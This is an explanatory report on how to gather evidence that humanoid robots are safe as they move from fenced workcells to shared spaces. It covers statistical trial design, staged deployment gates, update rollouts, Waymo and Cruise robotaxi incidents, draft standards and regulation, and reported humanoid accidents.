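The gap between Helix 2.5 and the comparison version, which succeeded about 9% of the time, is so large that 20 trials of each would probably have revealed it. A developer would need about 2,400 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller improvement, such as from 56% to 60%. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that robot researchers typically run 20 to 30 trials. With 25 trials, the confidence interval around a 56% success rate extends about 19 percentage points either way.

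If a developer checks the results after every robot trial and stops as soon as the new policy is ahead, an ordinary statistical test becomes less reliable, because each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for improvement. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks, so the developer can stop early when the difference is clear and continue when it isn't. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test that compares two policies by success or failure and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended the approach to scores for partial progress, which give more credit to a robot that drops a towel at the last fold than to one that never finds it.

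Safety engineers could use the same kind of test with a different score, such as the smallest distance between the robot's hand and a person's head. They can measure this distance on every run near a person, even though almost none of those runs causes an injury.

AnyRank compares several policies at once. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and the simplest way to keep the total risk of a wrong ranking at 5% is to give each pair a forty-fifth of it. Each comparison then needs much more data. AnyRank spreads the risk more efficiently:

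1. Before the trials begin, the developer divides the 5% among the pairs. Pairs that look easy to separate, for example in simulation, get a larger share.
2. The method chooses which policy to run next, favouring those in comparisons with a large share.
3. When it settles a comparison, that pair's share goes to the pairs still undecided.
4. The developer can stop at any time with a full or partial ranking, and the chance that it contains any mistake is at most 5%.

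Badithela and colleagues report that this needs up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than earlier methods with comparable guarantees. A misleading simulation may slow the ranking, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because only real trials settle a comparison. A safety gate could sensibly use simulation in the same way. However, the method assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the robot's tasks and surroundings, and repeated trials in the same 30 homes would not meet that assumption. It also ranks policies by their average score, so the best of ten may still be too dangerous to use.

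### A worked gate

No humanoid maker has published a complete safety gate, so the one sketched here uses assumed numbers. Suppose a company runs 50 humanoids of Digit 5's size behind panels, 20 hours a day, and wants 10 of them to share a warehouse floor with trained adults at a distance.

The hazard is a robot falling while somebody is within 3 m of it. Building cameras can record these falls whether or not anyone gets hurt. The company tolerates one such fall per million robot-hours. A circle with a radius of 3 m covers 28 m², and a toppling robot 1.8 m tall would hit a person standing in roughly 2 m² of it. If the direction of the fall is unrelated to where the person is, fewer than one in ten of these falls would hit them. At the tolerated rate, 500 robots would hit about one person every three or four years. Workers should have a say in whether this is acceptable, because they are the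 people who could be hit.

Showing this directly would take 3 million hours on the shared floor, or 41 years with 10 robots. The company therefore lays out the aisles so that people are within 3 m of a robot for at most 2% of its working hours, and checks this with the cameras. The robot then meets the tolerated rate if it falls at most once per 20,000 hours of working near people. Showing that takes 60,000 such hours without a fall.

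The robots can collect these hours behind the panels. Engineers feed false reports of nearby people into the control system, so that the robots slow down, step aside and sit as they would on the open floor. If the robots spend half their time reacting to these reports, 50 of them need 120 days, and they get less work done during those four months. This method also leaves out things that only real people do, such as pushing a robot or dropping a box at its feet. The next stage therefore starts with 10 robots instead of 500.

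The company has to decide beforehand what happens if a robot falls once during the test. It might extend the test to 95,000 hours and allow that one fall. But if a robot can pass either by completing the original test without a fall or by falling only once in the extended test, the chance of approving one that is right at the limit rises from 5% to almost 8%, so the company needs a somewhat longer test to keep the risk at 5%.

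On the shared floor, 10 robots together work only 1,400 hours a week, so the company has to watch for warning signs of a fall. Suppose each robot stumbled and recovered 10 times per 1,000 hours behind the panels. At that rate, the company should expect 14 stumbles a week on the shared floor. An alarm set at 24 stumbles a week would go off by chance in only about 1% of weeks if the rate hasn't changed, and in about four weeks out of five if it has doubled.

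The company also decides in advance when to step back:

| Event on the shared floor | Response |
|---|---|
| A robot falls with somebody within 3 m | Panels return that day at every site with the same robot and software |
| The cameras detect a person too close to a robot that has not reacted | Panels return at that site until engineers find the cause |
| Robots stumble 24 or more times in a week | Robots walk at half speed and people stay at least 5 m away until engineers find the cause |
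| People spend more than 2% of the robots' working time within 3 m | The company changes the layout or runs fewer robots |
| The cameras or logs stop working | Robots go back behind panels, and the hours don't count |

A single fall in the robots' first 10,000 hours on the shared floor justifies stepping back, even if nobody was hurt. If the robots met the tolerated rate, the chance of such a fall in that time would be only about 1%, so it is much more likely that the company's estimate was wrong than that the company was unlucky. Somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the rollout should have the authority to put the panels back.

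This gate covers only falls. The company needs a second gate, with its own tolerated rate and tests, for robots that walk into workers they haven't detected. The robots have to pass both before the company removes the panels.

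## When a safe record stops applying: new places, changed people, updated software

A robot that passes such a gate has built its record in one kind of place, among certain people and with one version of its software. When any of these changes, part of the record no longer applies, and the company has to work out which part.

### Counting encounters instead of hours

Digit's 65,000 hours behind barriers include almost no occasions when a person walked up to it while it was moving. This is the missing-encounters problem, in which the stage that protects people best also provides the least information about the next stage.

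Counting a safety record in hours can overstate the evidence when robots start meeting people more often. An encounter here means one occasion on which a person comes within the protective separation distance of a moving robot. Suppose a warehouse runs its robots at night, when each has two encounters an hour. After 10,000 hours without a dangerous encounter, the rule of three puts the upper bound at one per 3,333 hours. The company then moves the robots to the day shift, when each has 40 encounters an hour. If it still counts hours, it will keep the same bound. But the record covers only 20,000 encounters, so the bound is one dangerous encounter in about 6,700, and a robot on the day shift has that many in 167 hours. Counting hours therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of 20. A robot in a workcell has almost no encounters, so its record puts hardly any bound on how often they would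 be dangerous.

Encounters also differ. If one in 2,000 involves a crouching, half-hidden worker, the 20,000 on record include about ten of these. Handling all ten safely is still compatible with a failure rate of 26% in such encounters. The company should therefore log the type of each encounter, including the person's posture, the direction they came from and what they were carrying. Other hazards need other counts, because joint wear depends on hours and loads, and falls depend mostly on steps.

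A company can stage some of the missing encounters by paying employees to walk past a slow, unloaded robot. One pass a minute produces 3,000 encounters in 50 hours. These are useful, but the employees know they are in a test and will probably watch the robot more closely than a tired worker would.

### Waymo, city by city

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of machines with a safety record moving to new places. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has carried the public in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo has published injury rates for these cities and Atlanta, covering 271.3 million miles without a human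 driver up to June 2026. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's rates and mileages. A serious crash is one that seriously injured or killed someone.

| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human drivers | Serious crashes: Waymo | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | 9 |
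| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 1.9 |

Waymo's injury rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities, although the rate for human drivers varies more than threefold. Applying the Phoenix rate to Atlanta gives about five expected injury crashes, and there were about seven. This is encouraging evidence that a good record can carry over to a new place.

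The evidence on serious crashes is much thinner in a new city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of no serious crashes there. In Austin, the same probability is under 3%. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes an earlier Waymo statement that compared Atlanta's zero serious crashes with only 1.2 expected. Waymo operates in more than ten cities but publishes rates only where it has enough miles, so the newest cities are missing from the table.

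IIHS independently checked federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and found less uniform results. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. Their crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

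Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the figures for human drivers include old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage may come more from automatic emergency braking than from better driving software. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same article that combined safety statistics can understate unusual cases.

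Two recalls in 2026 support Koopman's point. In April and May, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such entries. Waymo has driven the most in these two areas, but its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and freeways were still a new setting for its cars.

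Flooding exposed another gap in April, when a Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio during severe weather. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported a recall of 3,791 vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the car was empty and had detected the water, but it only slowed down. On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded high-speed road, while it continued to develop a permanent fix. Narrowing the operating conditions before the repair is ready is the right order. Even with the new limits, floodwater in Atlanta later held up several more cars.

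A humanoid maker could describe a new place by its conditions instead of its address. Another warehouse with the same shelves may also have a ramp, forklifts or a loading dock that gets wet when it rains, and the maker needs separate evidence that the robot is safe around each of these.

### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

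Cruise designed the pull-over to make the car safer after a collision. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and failed to recognise the person under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The car's response suits most collisions but was terrible in this one. A humanoid's automatic responses could go wrong in the same way. In a workcell, a fallen robot can get up by itself without harming anyone, and this is useful. If it has fallen on someone, it may push against them with its hands and feet as it gets up. Lying still isn't safe either when the robot weighs 129 kg. A robot that works near people must therefore be able to recognise when someone may be underneath it, and staff need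 a way to lift it off. Years of successful recoveries behind panels would provide no evidence that the robot or the staff could do this.

Cruise's handling of the crash made the consequences worse. Koopman explains that remote staff saw and heard much of it within seconds, but the company's crisis team had to find out about the dragging for itself the next morning. Cruise also did not volunteer that information to regulators. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* recounts that California suspended the company's permits. Cruise also cut 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition (GM, 2024). The crash was therefore not the only cause of the withdrawal, but Cruise lost the trust it needed to continue because it concealed the dragging.

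### Where robotaxis are a poor guide

Waymo can enter a city with people at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) describes this approach for Madrid, planned for 2027, where human drivers will map the streets before specialists supervise tests. A safety driver can brake when the software makes a mistake, but an employee walking beside Digit 5 can't catch the robot when it falls.

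Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers, because police reports record how often people crash on the same streets. Waymo can therefore claim 82% fewer injury crashes. Nobody has comparable records of how often a person carrying a bin knocks over a colleague, let alone how often a parent carrying laundry steps on a child. A humanoid maker can set a tolerated accident rate, but it will struggle to show that the robot is safer than the person it replaces.

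Agility Robotics notes that cars have to stay on the road and can move only forwards, backwards, left or right, whereas a humanoid may have to go almost anywhere and do many different tasks. A stationary car also stays upright. Waymo gathers evidence much faster too, driving more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is about 270,000 hours a week, four times what Digit collected in nearly three years. Waymo's experience is a good argument for expanding one place at a time, but a humanoid maker that copied its pace would expand on far less evidence.

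### When people stop watching the robot

Even in the same building, a safety record can go out of date because people change how they behave. Suppose a robot fails to react in time in one encounter in 10,000, and a worker who is still wary of it steps aside in 95% of those cases. One encounter in 200,000 ends in a collision. A year later the worker is used to the robot and steps aside in only 70% of those cases. The collision rate is now six times as high, although the robot hasn't changed. A long period without accidents may have caused the change in the worker's behaviour, because it gives people a reason to stop watching the robot.

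People may trust a robot even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a wheeled robot guided 26 people to a room, making obvious navigation mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot when it directed them away from the door they had come in by. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the way they knew.

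The participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, and following a guide through smoke differs from walking past a machine at work. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that people will adjust their trust after seeing a robot make a mistake. A warehouse worker who has watched a humanoid drop a bin may still assume that it will stop for her.

A humanoid's shape may make this worse. Prather and Keller warn that its lifelike form leads people to expect more intelligence and emotional understanding than it has. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) say that people attribute intentions and social competence to such robots. They recommend a movable neck, partly so that the robot can glance at things and signal its attention. This could help people predict what it will do next. But a worker who sees the head turn towards her may conclude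 that the robot has detected her, when it has only moved its cameras. The signal would be safer if the robot gave it only after its safety system had detected a person.

Supervisors also lose attention. IIHS notes that drivers of partly automated cars get bored, and that many trust the system too much. The same could happen to a remote operator who watches a home robot do chores correctly for weeks.

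Long-term studies of humanoids in homes are scarce because few homes have had one. In a study published in 2017, Maartje de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 small robots in homes for six months and asked participants who stopped using them why. They concluded that enjoyment and ease of use attract people at first, but that people keep using a robot only if it is useful. The robots couldn't fall on anyone, so the study doesn't show how cautious people are near a heavy machine. But it suggests that the first weeks of a home trial aren't representative of later use.

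A company can measure this change by using building cameras to record how much room workers leave when they pass the robot, and whether they look at it first. If the typical gap shrinks from 2 m to 80 cm in six months, the early encounters no longer represent the current ones. The company could then slow the robots or restore some separation before anyone is hurt. It should also analyse encounters by how long each worker has worked around the robot, because including new staff in a single average would make experienced workers look more cautious than they are.

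### Children, and people who test the robot

A record from trained adults also contains little about people who interfere with a robot on purpose. In *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, Nomura and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had blocked a robot's path in a Japanese shopping centre and sometimes kicked or punched it. Most did it because they were curious how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it, and about half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing.

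A distance filter makes a robot back away when somebody walks towards it. Because this reaction is predictable, a curious child may soon turn it into a game. This might never happen in an office corridor, but in a living room it might happen 20 times in an afternoon, with the robot backing towards a sofa or the stairs. The robot could refuse to back into places it can't see, but then it would have to stop, and the child could reach it.

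In a 2015 study, Brščić and colleagues taught a robot to predict when children were likely to mistreat it and to leave beforehand. In a shopping centre, this reduced the mistreatment. Leaving is a reasonable strategy for a wheeled robot, but a biped that hurries away from excited children may trip over one of them.

Adults test robots too, for example by stepping in front of one to see whether it stops. An employee might do this to reassure a visitor. A good reason to forbid such tests is that each one depends on a safety function that the designers meant for emergencies.

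Some dangerous reactions are unintentional. Among the accidents collected in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, 15% of the warning signs concerned human behaviour, such as reaching in quickly, looking away or bending down. Eight of the 126 events were startle reactions, typically after a robot moved abruptly or restarted while the person wasn't paying attention. A worker who has stopped watching a quiet robot is easier to startle, so habituation can lead to this kind of accident even if the robot never touches anyone.

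### How retraining can damage old behaviour

A neural network uses the same numerical values for many skills. When developers train a bin-carrying policy to unload pallets, the training adjusts those values to reduce its errors with pallets. Unless the training data also include people leaning into the robot's path, the training does nothing to preserve the way the arm slows down for them, and the robot can lose that behaviour. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

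They often measure it as the average drop in success on earlier tasks:

F = average of (success rate when learned − success rate after later training)

*LIBERO*, a benchmark of simulated tasks published in 2023, trained policies on several tasks in sequence. Policies trained only on the newest task lost most of their success on earlier ones. Mixing in stored demonstrations of the old tasks reduced the loss considerably but did not remove it. Large policies trained on a lot of varied data may forget less than the small ones in that experiment. Still, in the recent work with the AgiBot fleet described earlier, further practice on only eight real robots left the policy worse at assembling stools.

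An average can hide a large drop in the behaviour that matters most. Suppose retraining leaves nine of a policy's ten measured behaviours unchanged, but its success at stopping for a crouching person falls from 95% to 55%. F is then only four percentage points, which a developer might accept in exchange for a new skill.

Keeping old recordings in the training set, as DAgger does, protects the behaviour those recordings contain. But if a company's recordings come from workcells, they show bins, carts and conveyors but hardly any people, so replaying them can't preserve what the policy learned about people in simulation. The developer has to keep the simulated encounters with people in the training set as well.

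A policy can also become unreliable when the policy itself hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues note that many manipulation methods often fail when the camera's viewpoint differs from the training data. A technician who replaces a head camera and mounts the new one at a slightly different angle can therefore change the robot's behaviour, even though the software version is the same.

### Releasing an update in steps

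Suppose a company wants to send the retrained pallet policy to 500 humanoids that work 20 hours a day among people. Humanoid makers have published little about how they release updates, but other companies that run software on many machines have developed methods that apply here.

The new policy first has to pass a frozen test suite, which nobody may alter to suit a new version. The suite should include every earlier incident and near miss that engineers can reproduce. Every safety behaviour needs its own minimum score, so that better pallet handling can't compensate for worse stopping. Engineers can add tests after a new kind of failure, but they shouldn't remove old ones. If engineers adjust 20 versions in response to their test results, the policy will gradually fit the tests better than the real work. Part of the suite should therefore stay hidden from the people who train the policy.

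In simulation, the company can run the old and new policies through the same 100,000 encounters and inspect those in which the new one comes closer to a person. This comparison is more trustworthy than a simulated accident rate, because errors in the simulated floor or pedestrians will often affect both policies similarly. It is less reliable if the new policy makes the robot move differently enough to encounter parts of the simulation that nobody has checked.

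Next, engineers run the new policy on working robots in shadow mode. It receives the real camera images and computes its actions, but only the old policy's commands reach the motors. At 20 encounters an hour, the fleet produces 200,000 comparisons a day. If the old policy slows down and the new one would not have in one encounter in 10,000, engineers get about 20 cases a day to examine, none of which put anyone in danger.

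Shadow mode is good at testing single decisions, such as whether to stop, but it can't show where the new policy's own actions would have led. If the new policy would step left and the old one steps right, the next image shows the result of stepping right. DAgger addresses the same problem in training. Balance is even harder to test this way, because every correction affects the next. And if both policies miss the same crouching worker, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

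The company then lets the new policy control ten robots, preferably at a site with experienced staff and during hours when engineers can respond. In a week, these robots work 1,400 hours and have 28,000 encounters. If none of the encounters is dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous encounters is one in about 9,300. But a fault that appears once in 65,000 hours has only a 2% chance of appearing that week. If the company then updated all 500 robots, they could all get the fault on the same day, and it would appear somewhere in the fleet about every six and a half days. Running 50 robots for a month first raises the chance of finding the fault to nearly 40%. The trial would still probably miss it, so the company has to keep watching after the full release.

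Rollback means returning to the previous version when something goes wrong. The company has to decide beforehand which events trigger it and who can order it, and keep the old version installed so that the switch doesn't depend on a download. A robot can't change policies in the middle of a step, so it should sit down first. The old version must also suit the current work. If the customer has already moved the robots from bins to pallets, restoring a policy that never learned to handle pallets would be dangerous, so the robots have to stop that task or go back to bins.

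Waymo's trouble with school buses shows what happens when a company relies on a repair too early. US cars must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash to let children on or off. After its cars illegally passed such buses in Atlanta and Austin, Waymo updated the software in all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Austin's school district counted at least five more passings after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

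On 12 January 2026, another Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote employee whether the bus's signals were active. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was still picking up children. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the US transport safety investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A release test for a robot with remote helpers therefore has to include the helpers, with the same video quality and the same few seconds to answer as they would have in use.

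Waymo could have kept its cars away from stopped school buses, or from school routes at pick-up times, until tests and operation had shown that the fix worked. A humanoid company can likewise withdraw its robots from one task or one area while the rest of the fleet keeps working.

### What a fixed safety layer covers

Repeating all this for every update is expensive and can delay repairs that would make people safer. Developers might avoid some of the repetition by using a fixed safety layer, a separate controller that stops the robot whenever a person comes too close, regardless of the policy's output. They might then be able to change the policy freely without having the layer approved again.

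This argument is sound for some hazards. If the policy learns a new way to grip a box, tests of how reliably the controller cuts the robot's speed at 4 m don't have to start again from zero. But the layer has to stay unchanged, including the learned detector that supplies it with people's positions. An update that improves the detector on average may still make it worse at finding people who are crouching.

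The robot must also remain able to do what the layer commands. In the earlier example, a biped requires a separation of 3.3 m if it needs one extra step to stop, and 4.3 m if it needs two. If the new policy makes the robot take longer strides or carry heavier boxes, it may need two extra steps instead of one. The layer would still issue its command at 3.3 m, as approved, and the robot would stop too late.

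The risk also depends on how often the policy needs the safety layer. Suppose the layer fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the old policy slows down for people by itself and needs the layer only once in 100 hours, the two fail together once in 10 million hours. A new policy that relies on the layer to slow the robot might need it every hour, which would raise the joint failure rate to once in 100,000 hours. A company should therefore treat a jump in safety stops as a reason to withdraw an update, even if every stop worked.

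Many hazards depend on things that a distance-based layer doesn't measure. The table lists six kinds of accident from *Toward Machine Risk Perception* and what such a layer could do about each.

| Accident | Events out of 126 | What a distance-based layer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Crushing or pinching during a handover | 12 | Little, because a handover requires closeness |
| Dropped object or tool | 11 | Keep people away, but not improve the grip |
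| Harm from a tool | 9 | Help only if it allows for the tool's length and direction |
| Loss of control while carrying something together | 8 | Little, because both hold the load |
| Startle reaction | 8 | Little, because an abrupt stop can also startle someone |
| Mishap during a stop or restart | 6 | Possibly cause it |

These make up 43% of the events. Half of the collection comes from online videos, so this share is not an accident rate, but it is too large to ignore. It excludes falls, which such a layer also can't reliably prevent. Agility Robotics adds the danger that a robot may misjudge whether to move something heavy or hot, which can't be detected from the robot's distance from people.

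A fixed layer therefore justifies a shorter review for some updates, and the company should decide which ones before it has an update it wants to release. If it retrains a policy on the same bins, at the same speed and with the same walking controller, it could use the frozen tests, shadow mode and a trial on a few robots without new impact or stopping tests. A new load or gait would require new stopping tests and new evidence about falls, because the old figures come from a robot that moved differently. A new detector would need new trials with crouching and half-hidden people. If the update allows the robot to hand objects to people, the company should treat it as a new stage and start again with a few robots and trained adults, whether or not the updated robot legally counts as a new machine.

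## Standards, certificates and incident reports

A company can write all these reviews into its procedures and then skip one when a customer is in a hurry. Few people outside the company could stop it. The customer can refuse to take down the panels, and a testing laboratory can refuse a certificate. California can suspend a robotaxi company's permits, as it did with Cruise, but no American agency has to approve a humanoid before it leaves its workcell. Workplace inspectors mostly get involved later. The European Union will give outside examiners a say over some robots from January 2027, and China is planning mandatory standards. Laboratories and regulators usually rely on technical standards, and the one for robots like Digit is still a draft.

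### ISO 25785-1 and the places it leaves out

The draft, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with dynamic stability, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in Seoul that the industry had struggled to agree on what a humanoid is. ISO therefore grouped the robots by how they balance rather than by shape.

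*ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal as published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, explains why the older standards don't suffice. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, on service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO approved the ISO 25785-1 project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026 they had a committee draft out for comment with the responsible technical committee. Once the committee agrees on a text, the draft goes to ISO's national members. At least 75% of those voting must approve it, and a final draft then needs the same majority, according to ISO (2026). Franklin expects publication around May 2028 and calls this a fast schedule. The requirements can change until then, so a maker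 that claims to meet the standard can only be referring to a draft.

Part 1 covers the robot alone. Part 2 will cover its installation at a site, including much of what a safety gate depends on, such as aisle width and how often people come close. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A biped that a person steers through its first weeks in a factory would therefore be outside the standard until it started to walk autonomously.

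The largest gap is that the draft standard doesn't cover robots used among the public. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. The standard would cover a humanoid stacking boxes in a supermarket's stockroom, but not the same robot carrying a box onto the shop floor. For homes and other non-industrial places, ISO points to ISO 13482. Agility Robotics describes this branch of standards as one for domestic and consumer robots such as mobility aids. A maker of home robots can use ISO 13482 to identify hazards, and can apply the draft's new balance rules voluntarily. But the draft, which is written specifically for robots that may fall, will only apply in workplaces with trained adults, so it won't cover homes with babies.

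### What the inspection of Digit covered

The safety inspection that Agility announced on 24 November 2025 took place at an online retailer's warehouse. The inspector came from a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises as competent to test products. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* explains that in such an inspection, the inspector checks the equipment as installed for mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards.

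This is stronger evidence than the company's own assurance, because an outsider examined a working installation. Agility says it could then expand Digit's work from sorting stations to recycling empty bins. But the company also calls Digit "regulatory-approved", which goes too far because OSHA recognises the laboratory and doesn't approve the robot. Agility notes that these inspections are site-specific, so a warehouse with a different floor or layout would need its own.

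Digit works behind barriers, so the inspection can't show that it is safe without them. Agility lists six standards that it considers relevant to humanoids, but doesn't name the laboratory or the tests it ran. A customer should ask for the report, especially the conditions under which the approval lapses.

### What Europe will require from January 2027

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to machines for homes as well as factories. Before selling a robot in the EU, the maker has to assess its risks and declare that it meets the safety requirements. For most machines, no outside body has to check this work.

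Learned safety functions are an exception. An independent examiner, known as a notified body, has to assess any system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to provide a safety function. Digit 5's person detector is an obvious candidate, though a maker could argue that a network it trains once and then freezes doesn't evolve by itself. A policy that only folds towels would not need this assessment, because it doesn't provide a safety function, even though its mistakes could hurt somebody.

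The regulation has further requirements for self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
- Software that provides safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and the maker has to keep them for a year. Records of which versions of the safety software were installed have to cover five years.
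- The risk assessment has to include the ways in which the maker intends the behaviour to evolve.

The first requirement comes close to making a robot's operating conditions legally binding. The records could help investigators find out which version a robot was running when it hit someone, which is often impossible to learn from a video.

A later physical or digital change to a robot counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. To meet the last condition, the change must require either guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine or part.

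A warehouse that removed the panels around its Digit 4 robots and connected laser scanners to their safety controllers would probably become the manufacturer of the modified system if Agility had not planned for the change. This is a good rule for staged deployment because it makes the company that gives people more access to the robots responsible for showing that the access is safe.

The test for a substantial modification works less well for retraining. If an update makes a robot worse at stopping for crouching people, the risk rises, but the remedy may be more training instead of a new guard. The maker will also usually have planned to send updates. Such an update may therefore never count as a substantial modification, and the maker would have to rely on its original risk assessment and release tests to catch the problem.

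ISO 25785-1 may eventually help makers show that they comply with the regulation. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned European standard on which work began in January 2026. But the regulation will apply more than a year before the standard is due, so makers and examiners will have to manage without it at first.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). For a humanoid on sale in 2027, the Machinery Regulation will therefore apply before these duties do.

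### The United States and China

OSHA has no specific standard for robots. It relies mainly on the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. Inspectors can fine an employer that ignores such a hazard, but the employer doesn't need their permission to start using robots. The clause protects employees, so it doesn't cover a family with a home robot, which comes under consumer product law. Agility Robotics mentions bipartisan efforts in Congress towards regulation similar to Europe's, and the company is helping to write an American technical report on balancing robots.

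China has moved further towards binding rules, although most are still proposals. More than 120 research institutions and companies worked on the country's first national system of humanoid standards, which includes a part on safety and ethics, according to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов*. In August 2026 the industry ministry published draft guidelines for expanding the system by 2028. The guidelines call for common ways to test humanoids and classify their abilities, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026).

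In December the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards. It allowed a week for public comment and 18 months to write each one, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). That schedule suggests they would be finished around mid-2028. The proposed ethics standard has attracted the most attention. It would require a robot to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on and forbid it to encourage emotional dependence, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance.

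That last rule could matter for a robot that helps somebody wash or get out of bed, but none of these requirements would keep the robot from falling on that person. The proposed tamper-proof identifier for each robot could be more useful for physical safety, because it would let investigators connect an accident to a particular machine and its history. There will soon be many machines to track, since China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year.

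### Incidents on video

Most of what the public knows about humanoid accidents comes from short clips. In one from China, a Unitree G1 dancing for an audience turned towards the front row, and its outstretched arm hit a child in the face and brushed another, according to Infobae. The Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child at a performance in China. This may be a second incident or a different description of the same one.

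At another Chinese demonstration, a robot kicked towards the engineer operating it. He avoided the first kick, but the second knocked the remote control out of his hands. He picked it up and regained control. Khaama Press, relaying Fox News, says no injuries were reported. Whatever caused the kicks, the setup was weak because the engineer had to stand within reach of the robot while holding the device he needed to control it.

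In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer tried to shake hands with a robot and then pushed its shoulder. The robot swayed, took up a fighting stance and moved towards him, kicking and swinging its arms, until two employees held it. Some viewers of a video of the incident suspected a stunt. The video alone does not show whether the robot was running a programmed routine, following an operator's commands or reacting to the push.

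| Incident | Reported harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| G1 hits a child at a show | Blow to the face, severity unreported | Unknown |
| Robot kicks at its engineer | None | Not announced |
| Robot advances on a customer in Saratov | None described | Unknown, possibly staged |
| Robot in a laboratory flails towards two technicians | None, they disconnected it in time | Unknown, began seconds after a command |
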